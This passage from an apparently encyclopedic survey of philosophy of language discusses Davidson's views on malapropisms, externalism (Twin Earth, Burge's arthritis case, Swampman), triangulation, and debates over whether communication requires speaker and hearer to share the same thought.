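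Lazurca tests the general claim with a story about eavesdropping. Jack tells Jill it is "very auspicious" that John didn't invite her to his party, and Jill replies that she had thought it "pretty ambitious". Both mean that it was suspicious. Jane overhears them and can't ask questions. Lazurca argues that, given enough time, Jane could work out that Jack's "auspicious" means the same as Jill's "ambitious", but not what either word means. Jack and Jill each start with a word whose meaning they know, while Jane knows only that the two words have the same meaning.

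The story is not a decisive argument against Davidson. His interpreter is often in Jane's position, and she learns more than how the words connect to one another by noticing what the speakers are responding to. If Jack and Jill both applied their words to a stranger trying car doors at night, Jane would have some evidence of what they meant. But the story is a reminder that people often understand speech that nobody designed for them. Sheridan's audience is also in Jane's position, and understands Mrs Malaprop because nearly all her other words are ordinary English. Overhearers rely more on common usage than partners in a conversation do, and Davidson's essay is almost entirely about partners.

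### Soup latrines and bromances

In 2017 Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argued that even Davidson's favourite examples depend on conventions. Suppose someone admires a fancy bowl and calls it a "soup latrine". From the setting, a hearer can tell that she means some vessel for liquid, but not which kind. He arrives at "tureen" because it sounds like "latrine", and this helps him only if "tureen" has its usual meaning. Lepore and Stone conclude that the speaner was trying to say "tureen", with its English meaning, but made an error in carrying out her plan.

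A defender of Davidson can accept that there was a plan and an error. The plan has to draw on words the speaker already knows, but she may use those words in her own way. Perhaps she was trying to say "soup tartine", because she has always called tureens "tartines". A hearer who knows this habit would then work out from "latrine" that she was trying to say "tartine" and meant a tureen, though no convention connects the two. Davidson never denied that people bring an established vocabulary to a conversation.

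This reply is enough to save his claim about what fixes the meaning of a word, but a hearer who has never met the speaker still has to start with "tureen" as most people use it. The kind of mistake the speaker makes also matters. Someone who blushes and says "Tureen, I mean" has failed to say the word she intended, which is how Lepore and Stone describe her. Their description doesn't fit Mrs Malaprop, who says exactly the word she intends and is mistaken about other people's English.

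Lepore and Stone's argument about invented words is weaker. Dave Carnie coined "bromance" in the 1990s, and people have disagreed since about which friendships it covers. Lepore and Stone think the word had no definite meaning until the community settled on one, because Carnie didn't know everything about the relationship he had named. But parents can name a baby Annie without knowing her blood type. And if people later extended the word to more friendships than Carnie had in mind, it must already have covered some.

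Conventions must also be learned, and Harris, in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, counts this among the problems for any theory that bases all communication on them. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, likewise argues from the way children learn to talk that intentions to communicate are more basic than conventions.

Elisabeth Camp (2016) raises a different difficulty, based on Davidson's own view that a word gets its meaning from its connections with many other words. A passing theory may last for a single sentence, and Camp doubts that anything so brief can supply these connections. The best answer is that a passing theory is a prior theory with a few changes. Mrs Malaprop's "epitaph" gets its meaning from the place that "epithet" has in other people's vocabulary, and the visitor's knowledge of hundreds of related words carries over.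 So Davidson does need prior theories to be fairly stable, because nobody could follow a speaker who changed the meanings of all her words at once.

### A shipload of pirates

Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, objects to the idea that people can communicate without a common language. He imagines a crew of pirates who each speak their own language, one a variant of English, another of Chinese, another of Arabic. On Davidson's view, the crew could communicate perfectly well if each pirate could interpret all the others. Gauker calls this model untenable. He argues that what one person's words mean depends on what they mean when other members of the community use them, because people rely on one another, and often on experts, to settle what words apply to.

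People do rely on one another in this way, but it isn't clear that they must use the same words to do it. Suppose the English pirate can't tell scurvy from other illnesses and leaves the matter to the ship's surgeon, who speaks only Arabic. He can use "scurvy" for whatever illness the surgeon identifies by her own word. The meaning of his word then depends on someone else, as Gauker says it should, though nobody else on board uses it. Working this way would be very inefficient, which explains why no such crews exist, but it doesn't show that they couldn't understand each other.

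Gauker also thinks that Davidson overlooks the simplest kind of communication. A tourist asks him the way to St Peter's church, and he tells her to go to the end of the street and turn left at the crucifix. Neither of them thinks about what the other's words mean. Davidson can reply, as before, that his theory only describes what the tourist is able to do. But Gauker can fairly ask what the description adds if something else already explains why she turns left.

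Gauker's own explanation is that speech affects the mental images people use to solve practical problems. For example, directions to a church limit the ways a tourist can picture her route. Gauker says that she doesn't receive the speaker's images from them, and that the speaker couldn't expect hers to be of the same kind. Although Gauker rejects Davidson's view that speakers need no common language, he agrees that understanding doesn't require matching images.

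### Established practice

Wittgenstein seems to disagree with Davidson about words used in a new way only once. In §199 of the *Philosophical Investigations* he says that there can't have been just one occasion on which just one person followed a rule, and that following a rule, like playing chess, is a custom. Davidson says that a single use of "epitaph" is enough to give the word a new role.

The two claims are compatible, because Mrs Malaprop's word gets its role from an established one. The visitor knows how people use "epithet", and he is used to people muddling words that sound alike. Nobody could take a noise to be a slip if there were no regular way of talking for it to depart from. Wittgenstein requires custom for there to be correct use at all, but he could allow a particular word to depart from custom sometimes.

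Wittgenstein and Davidson differ more over why custom matters. Wittgenstein holds that justification ends in training and shared habits. Davidson thinks shared habits make it easier to guess what other people mean, though the same guess could in principle rest on other evidence.

Davidson therefore needs his own account of what it is to go on using a word in the same way, and he offers one in "The Social Aspect of Language" (1994). On his account, the question of whether someone is going on in the same way makes sense only when there are at least two people, each of whom has learned to connect the other's reactions with the things they both react to. One of them goes on as before if he doesn't upset the other's expectations.

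Lepore and Ludwig object that this isn't enough. Suppose Anna and Ben see a wax apple in a bowl and both say "apple". Neither surprises the other, so by this test they have gone on in the same way, but both have misapplied the word. Lepore and Ludwig suspect that there is no informative account of what it is to follow the same rule, beyond the speaker's intention to go on using the word as she did before. If they are right, Davidson has replaced Wittgenstein's community with a pair of speakers and still has to explain how both can be wrong.

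## How a shared world fixes what words are about

When Anna and Ben both call a wax apple an "apple", they agree but are both wrong. Something besides their agreement must connect the word with real apples, and since the 1970s many philosophers have looked for it in the speakers' surroundings. *Externalism* is the view that what a person's words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside her head.

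Externalists often argue for this from the reverse case, in which two people have the same inner states but their words differ in meaning. If such a case is possible, Ben could have inner states exactly like Anna's and still not mean what she does.

### Water on Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like ours, where some people speak English. The liquid they call "water" fills their lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound from H₂O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. Astronauts from Earth would suppose at first that "water" meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

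Putnam then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. He supposes that Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth are exact duplicates, down to the words that run through their heads. Putnam holds that Oscar₁'s word "water" still applied only to H₂O and Oscar₂'s only to XYZ. When someone points to a glass and says "This is water", the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and scientists may take a long time to find out what that includes. If a bottle of XYZ had reached Earth in 1750, Oscar₁ would have called it "water" and been mistaken. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

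Putnam says that his stories don't depend on the two Oscars being exact duplicates, which critics often object they couldn't be, since human bodies are mostly water. Another of his examples avoids the difficulty anyway. He says that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one is exactly the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" still applies only to elms. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, his double there would mean beeches by "elm" while having the same thoughts.

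The claim that only H₂O could count as water is harder to defend. Davidson, who agrees with Putnam's general conclusion, points out that "water" might apply to anything enough like water to be odourless and drinkable and to support swimming and sailing. In that case the Oscars meant the same thing. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam said he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. He still thought that a dictionary should treat the words as differing in meaning.

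Searle resists the conclusion itself. On his view, a speaker may have in mind that water is whatever has the same structure as the stuff causing *this* experience. Both Oscars have that in mind, but it picks out different liquids because each has his own experience. *Where After All Are the Meanings?* sides with Searle, and notes that if Putnam is right, people in some way mean more than they know. Searle's reply shows that the Oscars share something that deserves the name "meaning", but their sentences have different truth conditions because they live in different places. If content is a matter of truth conditions, their inner states don't settle the content of what they say.

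### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that a person's thoughts also depend on how other people talk. He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

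Burge next supposes that the same man had lived in a different community. His body has the same history, he has the same pains, and he hears the same words at the same times. But in this community, doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

Finally, Burge argues that the man in the second community doesn't believe he has arthritis in his thigh, since none of his words means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may be true. Burge concludes that the contents of the man's thoughts differ between the two communities because of his social environment, though everything inside him is the same.

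The patient's reaction is good evidence for Burge's description of the original case. The patient could have told the doctor that he used the word in his own way, but he took what she said to show that he had been wrong about his leg.

Davidson is not persuaded. He says he used to think that arthritis had to come from calcium deposits. Suppose that, while he still believed this, he and his better-informed friend Arthur both said "Carl has arthritis", and Smith passed this on by telephone to a doctor who was trying to diagnose Carl. Smith would mislead the doctor unless he added that Davidson thought arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes this to show that he and Arthur didn't believe quite the same thing. Burge can answer that the short report was true but misleading, as many true reports are. Our habits of reporting beliefs seem too loose to settle the matter. A doctor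 can ask her patient what he takes "arthritis" to cover without deciding whose concept he has.

Davidson also thinks that Burge's view conflicts with people's knowledge of their own minds, since a man who is wrong about a word's dictionary meaning would often be wrong about what he thinks. But any externalist faces a version of this problem, because if Oscar₁'s thoughts depend on chemistry he has never heard of, it is unclear how he knows what he is thinking.

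Davidson answers by comparing thoughts to sunburn. A burn counts as *sunburn* only if the sun caused it, even if another burn looks exactly the same, but sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a thought can be in the head even though we identify it by its relation to something outside. A review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, makes a similar point against Putnam's slogan. Davidson adds that whatever makes Oscar₁'s thought a thought about water also makes his thought *that he is thinking about water* a thought about water, so the two thoughts can't be about different things. This seems right, but the same reasoning appears to protect the self-knowledge of Burge's patient. If other people's usage helps determine what he believes, it also helps determine what he believes that he believes.

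### Swampman

Davidson's own story comes from "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp and appears to return the greetings of Davidson's friends in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

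Davidson says that Swampman doesn't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Swampman also doesn't mean *house* by "house", because he didn't learn the sound in circumstances that could give it that meaning, or any other. Davidson concludes that Swampman means nothing by his noises and has no thoughts. He uses the story to argue that meaning and thought depend on a history of contact with the world.

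Many people find it incredible that Swampman at first has no thoughts and means nothing by his words. Unlike Block's machine, which only looked up its replies, Swampman has a brain that works exactly as Davidson's did. Putnam called it "absurd" to suppose that his own exact duplicate was in a psychological state "one bit different" from his, though he meant states defined without reference to anything outside the person. Davidson allows in a footnote that Swampman could come to think, given time to acquire the right history. This makes the story less harsh but also odder, because at some point in the next few weeks Swampman's noises would begin to mean something, and neither he nor anyone else would notice.

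The case also fits awkwardly with radical interpretation. An interpreter who watched Swampman on many rainy days would find him as easy to interpret as Kurt. By then Swampman would have some history with rain, so Davidson could agree that he meant rain by "rain". But the interpreter would naturally suppose he had meant it on the first day too.

Davidson bases externalism on how people learn words and interpret one another, not on the story. He writes that his arguments require no science fiction, and elsewhere says he generally distrusts thought experiments about what we would say in situations that never arise. If someone holds a sentence true when, and only when, she sees the moon, it probably means something like "There's the moon". Not every word needs such a direct connection. Someone who learned from books what a guanaco is can still mean guanaco by the word, even if he mistakes llamas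 for guanacos whenever he sees them, because he explains the word by others, such as "animal" and "camel". But Davidson thinks some of a speaker's words must get their meaning directly from what causes her to use them.

### Which cause a word is about

A child sees a table and says "table". Light reflects off the table into his eyes, and signals travel along his nerves. The table, the light and the signals all help to cause what he says, so why is the word about the table? If a word were about its most reliable cause, "table" would be about the signals, because they produce the response every time, while the table produces it only when the child is looking and the light is good.

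Davidson calls his answer *triangulation*, which is his account of how two creatures reacting to each other and to a common cause fix what their thoughts are about. In "The Second Person" (1992) he explains it with a child and a teacher:

1. The child reacts in similar ways to tables. When there is one in front of him, he makes a sound like "table".
2. The teacher also groups tables together, without having to think about it.
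3. The teacher hears the child's sounds as similar, and rewards him when he makes them near a table.
4. The child finds the teacher's rewarding reactions similar, and connects them with his own sounds.
5. One line runs from the child towards the cause of his reaction, and another from the teacher towards the cause of hers. They meet at the table.

Different light reaches the child and the teacher, and their nerve signals are separate, but the same table causes both their responses. The lamp that lights the room is also a common cause, but the child doesn't say "table" when the table is gone and the lamp is still on.

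In "Rational Animals" (1982) Davidson compares working out what a child is reacting to with judging distance. Someone bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay but often not how far away it was. If he could move, he could take a second bearing and find where the lines crossed. For thought, the second bearing has to come from another creature. Davidson claims that if a creature were entirely alone, there would be no answer to the question of what it was reacting to, not merely that we couldn't find the answer out.

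The table is also a wooden thing, a flat surface and a piece of furniture, so locating the cause doesn't settle which of its features the word is about. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, calls this the *aspect problem*. She calls the question of how far along the causal chain the cause lies the *distance problem*. Davidson says that the relevant feature is the one that typically causes similar responses, and that responses count as similar if other people find them so. If the child calls a sideboard a "table", the teacher doesn't smile. The child can learn from this because he and the teacher naturally tend to sort things in the same ways.

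### How two creatures can get something wrong

Davidson's other problem is how anyone gets the idea of a mistake. We can say that a sunflower has made a mistake if it turns towards an electric lamp, but the sunflower can't think that it has made one. In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson holds that believing something requires grasping the difference between what one takes to be true and what is true.

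Triangulation is meant to make room for that difference. Davidson mentions monkeys that make one sound for snakes, another for eagles and a third for lions, while the monkeys that hear it climb, run or hide depending on the danger. Suppose a monkey gives the eagle call and the others look up at an empty sky. They have learned to expect an eagle with that call, but this time there is none. Davidson's point is that such failures give the idea of error something to apply to, not that the majority is always right.

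In Davidson's view, the monkeys still don't have the idea, because nothing shows that they think of the call as *false*. That requires two creatures who can tell each other how things are. When Anna says there is milk in the fridge and Ben says there isn't, each can understand the other's claim, and both know that opening the door will show who is right.

This helps with the wax apple. Anna and Ben learned the word "apple" from apples, and apples have usually caused them to say it. When Ben bites the thing in the bowl and says "That's not an apple", and Anna agrees, they show that they were not using the word for things that merely look like apples. Davidson tells a similar story about a speaker who calls a mechanical mouse by his word for mice. The interpreter can open it up, show him the clockwork and see what he says. But Anna and Ben were already wrong before the bite, and to say so we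 have to rely on how they would have reacted. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes those reactions the correct ones, and triangulation doesn't explain that.

### Whether triangulation presupposes thought

Davidson says that for the child to have the concept of a table, the child and his teacher must each know that the other has the same object in mind, which requires them to talk to each other. Critics reply that people who know this already have thoughts. If two creatures and an object can form the triangle without the creatures having thoughts, the triangle seems too weak to give a word a definite content, as the monkey example suggests. If the creatures must already have thoughts, the triangle can't explain where thoughts come from.

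Davidson accepts a good part of this. He separates the simple kind of triangle, which animals can form and which came earlier, from the kind that includes language. He thinks that beliefs, desires, intentions and language then arrive more or less together, since each depends on the others. In "The Emergence of Thought" (1997), he says that we have good words for mindless nature and for thinking people, but none for what lies between.

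The fullest defence is in *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument* (2016), by Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen, two of his former students. On Verheggen's reading, Davidson asks what must be true of anyone who means something, and isn't trying to build thought out of something simpler. Her argument, which she set out again in her 2020 reply, starts from the aspect problem. Any set of causes has endlessly many features in common, so the speaker herself must help to determine which causes count as similar. To do that, she has to distinguish what seems similar to her from what is similar, so she needs the idea of an objective fact. Two people who talk can get this idea by disagreeing and then settling the question in a way that doesn't depend on either one's say-so. A person who had always been alone could settle disagreements with herself only by her own judgment, so whatever seemed right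 to her would be right.

Kirk Ludwig objects that a second person makes no difference, because the causes of the reactions two people share are just as ambiguous as the causes of one person's. Verheggen answers that Ludwig is looking at the pair from outside, as someone trying to work out what they mean from their behaviour, whereas the account makes sense only from the participants' point of view.

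This is a fair defence against the charge of circularity, because an account of several things that depend on one another can mention them all without fault. But the account then explains less than we would expect from Davidson's table example, and its interesting conclusion depends on whether someone who had always been alone could ever discover a mistake.

Davidson discusses a case that suggests she could. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagines Arthur, a sort of superdog from another planet who hatches on earth, alone and without language. People watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur works metal. One day he heats a new kind, hammers it, and finds that it won't bend. He tries again, paces, and sits still for a quarter of an hour. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is *surprised*, he has thoughts. For Davidson, a man who reaches into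 his pocket for a coin and finds none is surprised only if he realises that what he believed was false. Being startled doesn't require this.

Arthur learned he was wrong when the metal didn't bend, and this didn't depend on his own decision or anyone else's judgment. Verheggen could answer that the metal's failure to bend leaves open whether Arthur had misjudged this piece or whether his idea of metal never covered it. But if another superdog had been there, both might have been equally unsure. Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show that only communication could give a creature the idea of objective truth, and he offers the comparison with judging distance in place of an argument.

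### Dogs and infants

Davidson's view implies that dogs and babies have no beliefs. Norman Malcolm had described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple, and the dog stands barking at the foot of the oak. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would rightly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson considers a dog said to believe that a cat climbed an oak, which happens to be the oldest tree nearby. He asks whether the dog also believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree. The question makes sense for a person, who could believe one without the other, but Davidson can't see how to tell the two beliefs apart in a dog. He also doubts that the dog can think of anything as a tree, since this would require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow and need water.

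People predict what dogs will do by attributing beliefs to them. Davidson replies that someone who knew nothing about a heat-seeking missile might predict its path by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. As he partly concedes, this is a weaker objection to attributing beliefs to dogs than it looks. People designed the missile to behave that way, which explains its path better than a desire does, but we often have no better explanation of what a dog does.

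The oak argument shows that "oak" and "oldest tree" draw distinctions the dog doesn't draw, but the dog may still be in a state that is true or false. Perhaps it takes the cat to be up *there*, in a way that no English sentence captures exactly, and is mistaken because the cat is somewhere else. When it hears a miaow from the maple and runs over, it has changed its mind about where the cat is, whether or not it has the concept of doing so.

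The result is equally awkward when applied to infants. Davidson says that a child who utters a few words in the right situations is not yet saying anything with them, though he must begin this way to learn to speak. But it is easier to see how children learn their first words if they already have some expectations about what they see and some idea of what the teacher is looking at. One could keep Davidson's explanation of why the child's word is about the table and give up his claim that the child had no beliefs until he could talk. Davidson would object that the child's simpler state before then isn't belief as he understands it. Much of the dispute is then about how to use the word "belief".

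### A community, one other person, or a possible visitor

Davidson begins "The Second Person" with a line from §457 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein compares meaning something to going up to someone. Davidson thinks he may have reached Wittgenstein's own conclusion, that language is necessarily social, but he disagrees with Kripke about what this involves. On Kripke's account, a speaker counts as meaning something if she goes on using words as others would. Davidson replies that he knows of no reason why two people couldn't understand each other even if their vocal cords were so different that neither could make the other's sounds. On his view, the only standard a speaker must meet is her own aim of being understood.

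The views differ most clearly over someone who has been alone all his life. Montminy distinguishes Davidson's two reasons for denying that such a Robinson Crusoe could speak or think. The first is that nobody else is there to help pick out the relevant cause of what he says, and the second is that he could not acquire the concept of objective truth.

| | What a speaker needs | Must others use words as he does? | Could a lifelong Crusoe have a language? |
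|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's Wittgenstein | A community that can judge what he says | Yes, for the most part | Yes, if we apply our community's tests to him |
| Davidson | At least one person he has communicated with | No | No |
| Wittgenstein, as Candlish and Wrisley read him | Words that other people could learn | No | Yes |

Jonathan Ellis notes in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that some philosophers take Davidson to require much less, holding that having a belief is nothing more than being interpretable as having it. On that reading, Crusoe could have beliefs. Verheggen insists that Davidson requires actual interpretation. In *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2018), she argues that triangulation vindicates his earlier assumptions that language is essentially public and that a speaker needs the concept of objectivity.

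Suppose Crusoe cuts a notch in a post for every goat in his pen, and adds another when he recounts and finds he missed one. A visitor lands and learns the system. Both now react to the goats, so by Davidson's test the notches are about goats. But on Davidson's view they were about nothing before the visitor came, which is hard to believe, since Crusoe was cutting them for the same reasons and correcting them in the same way. The goats were already there for someone else to react to, and that seems enough to make them, rather than the light reaching Crusoe's eyes, what he was counting.

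Davidson could say that the notches only seem to have had a meaning because we imagine ourselves on the island, looking at the goats with Crusoe. That may be true of how we picture the case, but it doesn't show that Crusoe needed us there for his notches to mean something. The requirement that others *could* understand him still excludes the private diarist, whose "S" nobody else could learn, but it allows Crusoe's notches to be about goats.

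## Whether speaker and hearer need the same thought

Once a visitor to Crusoe's island has learned what the notches mean, he and Crusoe both think about the goats. On the thought-transfer model, they understand each other only if they think the same thought. Davidson requires only that they interpret the speaker's words the same way, and some philosophers now think that even this is too much to require.

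### Why a shared thought seems necessary

In *Do Demonstratives Have Senses?*, Heck (2002) rejects the model but explains its appeal. Suppose Ben is looking for John, and Anna tells him, "John has gone fishing." Ben stops looking because he recognises which belief her words express and believes her. The simplest explanation is that what Anna believes, what her sentence means and what Ben comes to believe are all the same.

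The model also gives a simple account of disagreement. If Ben answers, "No, he hasn't", he rejects the same thing that Anna accepts. If Anna tells somebody else the next day, she seems to have kept one belief overnight and passed it on twice.

Fodor thought that psychology needs shared concepts too. In *Are Concepts Public?*, Lalumera (2005) sets out his argument. Psychologists explain what people do by generalisations such as "Thirsty people seek water". If everybody else's concept of water differed from his, Fodor argued, it would be literally true that "only I have ever wanted a drink of water", and the generalisation would apply to nobody else. The word "water" would also mean something different when anyone else used it. He concluded that concepts must be *public*, meaning that many people can have the same one.

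Fodor used this conclusion against most psychological theories of concepts, which treat a concept as the knowledge or skill a person uses to sort things. No two people know exactly the same things about dogs, so on these theories no two people have the same concept of a dog. On Fodor's own theory, a concept is not made up of such knowledge or skill, and anyone with an inner symbol connected to dogs in the right way has the concept of a dog.

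Lalumera replies that "public" can mean less than Fodor supposes. Two people's concepts might refer to the same things and contain the same information about them, refer to the same things and contain similar information, or only refer to the same things. Lalumera thinks that sharing reference is enough for a conversation to start, and that conversation then makes people's concepts similar enough for psychology. A child spends years learning what other people call a dog and what they say about dogs, and people can acquire the concept of a mortgage or an election only in this way. Communication would then produce much of the sharing that Fodor thought it required.

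This is a good reply about which comes first, but it assumes that a hearer can understand a speaker just by thinking of the right thing, and a well-known example shows that this isn't enough.

### The man on the television

The American philosopher Brian Loar published this example in 1976. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. They are now watching a television interview, and neither realises that the man being interviewed is the man on the train. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the television. Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones has misunderstood Smith, even though he has the right man in mind and what he takes Smith to have said is true in the same conditions as what Smith said.

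Valente, in *Communicating and Disagreeing with Distinct Concepts*, calls this the most vivid argument for shared concepts. If matching truth conditions aren't enough for understanding, perhaps Smith and Jones also need to think of the man through the same concept. Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, suggests that Jones lacks knowledge, because he is right about whom Smith means only by luck.

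Both explanations fit the stockbroker example, but they differ on the case of a hearer who knows whom the speaker means and is confused about something else.

### Paderewski at the concert and at the rally

Philosophers have generalized Frege's point about the morning star and the evening star into a principle called *Frege's constraint*. If a person can rationally accept one thought while rejecting another, the two thoughts are different.

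In 1979 Kripke described a man named Peter who learns that someone called Paderewski is a fine pianist. Later, among other people, Peter hears of a Polish politician called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians ever have musical talent, so he concludes that there are two men of that name. In fact there is only one. Valente and Onofri add Petra, who knows this, and derive a contradiction:

1. Petra has one belief about Paderewski's talent. She expresses the same thought when she says "Paderewski has musical talent" at a concert he has just given and again at a rally where he has just spoken.
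2. Peter understands her both times. At the concert he takes her to mean the pianist, and at the rally he takes her to mean the politician, so each time he has the right man.
3. By the transfer model, Peter's thought at the concert is the same as Petra's, and so is his thought at the rally.
4. Two things that are identical with a third are identical with each other, so Peter has the same thought on both occasions.
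5. Peter accepts what Petra says at the concert and rejects what she says at the rally. He isn't being irrational, since his mistake is about how many Paderewskis there are. By Frege's constraint, then, he has two different thoughts.

Steps 4 and 5 can't both be true. We could avoid the contradiction by denying step 1 and holding that Petra expresses a different thought each time. But she formed one belief about Paderewski and has kept it. By contrast, someone might meet Bob and decide that he is a lawyer, then days later see him in the street, not recognise him, and decide from his manner that this man is a lawyer. That person has two beliefs about Bob, whereas Petra knows throughout that she is thinking of one man.

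Another response is to deny that Peter understands Petra. Samuel Cumming holds that communication requires the speaker's and hearer's mental symbols to correspond one to one, and Peter has two symbols for Paderewski where Petra has one. Valente and Onofri reply with a case in which Paderewski himself overhears his friends praising Paderewski's talent and modestly concludes that they mean someone else with that name. He misunderstands them on this occasion, but on Cumming's account he will also misunderstand every later remark that contains his name, even when his friends are plainly talking about him.

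The puzzle also arises for sentences without names. A guest at a party tells Peter, "I have musical talent", and Peter believes him. A few hours later the same man says the same thing from a distant stage, and Peter, who doesn't recognise him, thinks he is boasting. It is hard to deny that Peter understood him both times, since otherwise nobody would understand the word "I" from a speaker they had failed to recognise.

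A third way out is to give up Frege's constraint. Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye hold that concepts are the same if and only if they have the same origin. All of Peter's uses of "Paderewski" go back to the naming of one child, so he accepts and rejects a single thought. He is still rational because he doesn't know this. This may be right about names, but Valente and Onofri argue that it can't be extended to a version of the case in which Petra says "You have musical talent" to the man at the party and again to the man on the stage. Sainsbury and Tye themselves say that someone who sees two parts of one long ship through different windows, and takes them for two ships, forms two concepts. Peter is in the same position with the man he has seen twice.

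Onofri had earlier tried to keep both principles by redefining sameness of thought. Two thoughts are *linked* if their thinkers know that the thoughts ascribe the same property to the same thing. Thoughts are the same if they are linked directly or through a chain of other thoughts. The definition allows chains because identity is transitive and direct linking is not. But a chain also connects Peter's two thoughts, since his thought at the concert is linked to Petra's belief, which is linked to his thought at the rally. They would therefore be the same thought, which Frege's constraint rules out. Onofri has since partly abandoned this account.

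Valente and Onofri conclude that the transfer model should be abandoned. Duhau (2012), in *The Myth of Concept Publicity*, likewise refuses to give up Frege's constraint and accepts that concepts are not public.

The puzzle refutes the model only if thoughts are as finely divided as Frege took them to be. If a thought is just a truth condition, Peter has the same thought both times, and he can rationally accept it once and reject it once because he can't tell that it is the same. Frege's constraint doesn't hold for truth conditions. Petra and Peter do share a truth condition on both occasions, so perhaps understanding requires that.

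### Thoughts the hearer can't have

Heck's own objection to the model also depends on distinguishing thoughts finely. When someone says "I am a philosopher", she expresses the self-conscious belief that she herself is a philosopher. Heck says another person "cannot so much as entertain that belief". Frege faced the same difficulty in his example of Dr. Lauben, and proposed a second thought that Lauben could share with others. Heck instead gives up the requirement that speaker and hearer share a thought.

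When Anna says "My arm hurts", Ben understands her by thinking that *her* arm hurts. If he copied her and thought "My arm hurts", he would misunderstand her. According to the philosopher François Recanati, the hearer's thought has to change to make up for the change in point of view, so that the truth condition stays the same.

Heck makes a similar point about a bottle that two people see from different sides. A man who walks round it without realising it is the same bottle might believe from one side that it is half-empty and deny it from the other. By Frege's constraint, the thoughts he has from the two sides are different. Yet if Anna says "That bottle is half-empty", Ben can understand her from across the table, as long as he knows which bottle she means.

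### When the truth conditions differ too

Other examples suggest that the speaker's and hearer's thoughts needn't even have the same truth conditions. Simpson (2024), in *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, discusses one from Ray Buchanan. Two friends are getting ready for a party, and one says, "Every beer is in the bucket." She doesn't mean every beer in the world. She might mean every beer they bought for the party, every beer in the house or every beer they are going to serve. These differ in truth conditions. If a neighbour left a beer in the fridge, for example, the first could be true while the second was false. But she has none of them in particular in mind, and her friend doesn't have to pick one to understand her.

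Buchanan concludes that she expresses a *type* of proposition, and that her friend understands her if he grasps any proposition of that type. Hodgson (2018), in *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions*, holds that she means many propositions at once. The friends could then have more propositions in common, though the hearer is unlikely to think of every one she means.

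Abreu Zavaleta argues in *Communication and Variance* that the mismatch is nearly universal. Suppose Anna points to a box and tells Ben that it is heavy. On a scale of heaviness from 0 to 1, Anna might count things as heavy from 0.7 upwards and Ben from 0.71. Very many standards are this close together and none is the obvious choice, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if Anna and Ben had exactly the same one. Abreu Zavaleta compares them to two ordinary thermometers in the same liquid, whose readings are close but hardly ever identical. The same is true of "Carla likes to run", because people differ about the pace at which jogging becomes running.

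Appealing to more natural standards doesn't help, because ten minutes a mile is no more natural a limit for running than ten minutes and four seconds. Anna and Ben also can't rely on what they both take for granted, because they see and estimate things slightly differently. Vague standards raise the same problem, because there are just as many slightly different vague ones.

Davidson has a partial answer. If nothing Anna would ever say or do distinguished a standard of 0.7 from one of 0.71, he would deny that she had one rather than the other, so Ben couldn't be wrong about which it was. But this answer doesn't cover differences that show up in behaviour, and Abreu Zavaleta also gives an example of those. Of seven neighbouring shades, numbered 1 to 7, Anna calls shades 2 to 5 "green" and John calls shades 3 to 6 "green". Anna tells John that her new house, which is shade 4, is green.

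John has taken her remark to have a different truth condition from the one she intended. Still, he has learned something true about the house, for instance that it is neither shade 1 nor shade 7. If he doubted her, she could show him a photograph and settle the matter. He could probably find the house, though he might have driven past it if it had been shade 2. Abreu Zavaleta concludes that communication can succeed in different ways. A conversation can pass on relevant information, let people disagree about something real, or help them do what they want, and it may achieve one of these without the others.

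Davidson can call John's understanding good but incomplete, since he says only that *complete* understanding requires the two interpretations to coincide. This position is consistent, but it makes complete understanding rarer than it seemed when the visitor worked out Mrs Malaprop's "epitaphs".

### Similar thoughts

One natural suggestion is that the hearer's thought only has to be similar to the speaker's. Peter Pagin defends a view of this kind. Valente and Onofri illustrate its appeal by noting that someone who counts the racehorse Secretariat as an athlete can talk about athletes with someone who doesn't.

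Pollock, in *Mental content, holism and communication*, goes further, holding that no two people ever share exactly the same content and that communication succeeds to the degree that their contents are similar. Pollock considers this an advantage over theories like Burge's, which allow a person to have a concept that he only partly understands. Burge's patient shares the concept of arthritis with his doctor, but if she tells him that his arthritis is spreading, he may worry about the wrong part of his leg. Sharing the concept doesn't explain how well he understood her, so Burge needs another explanation.

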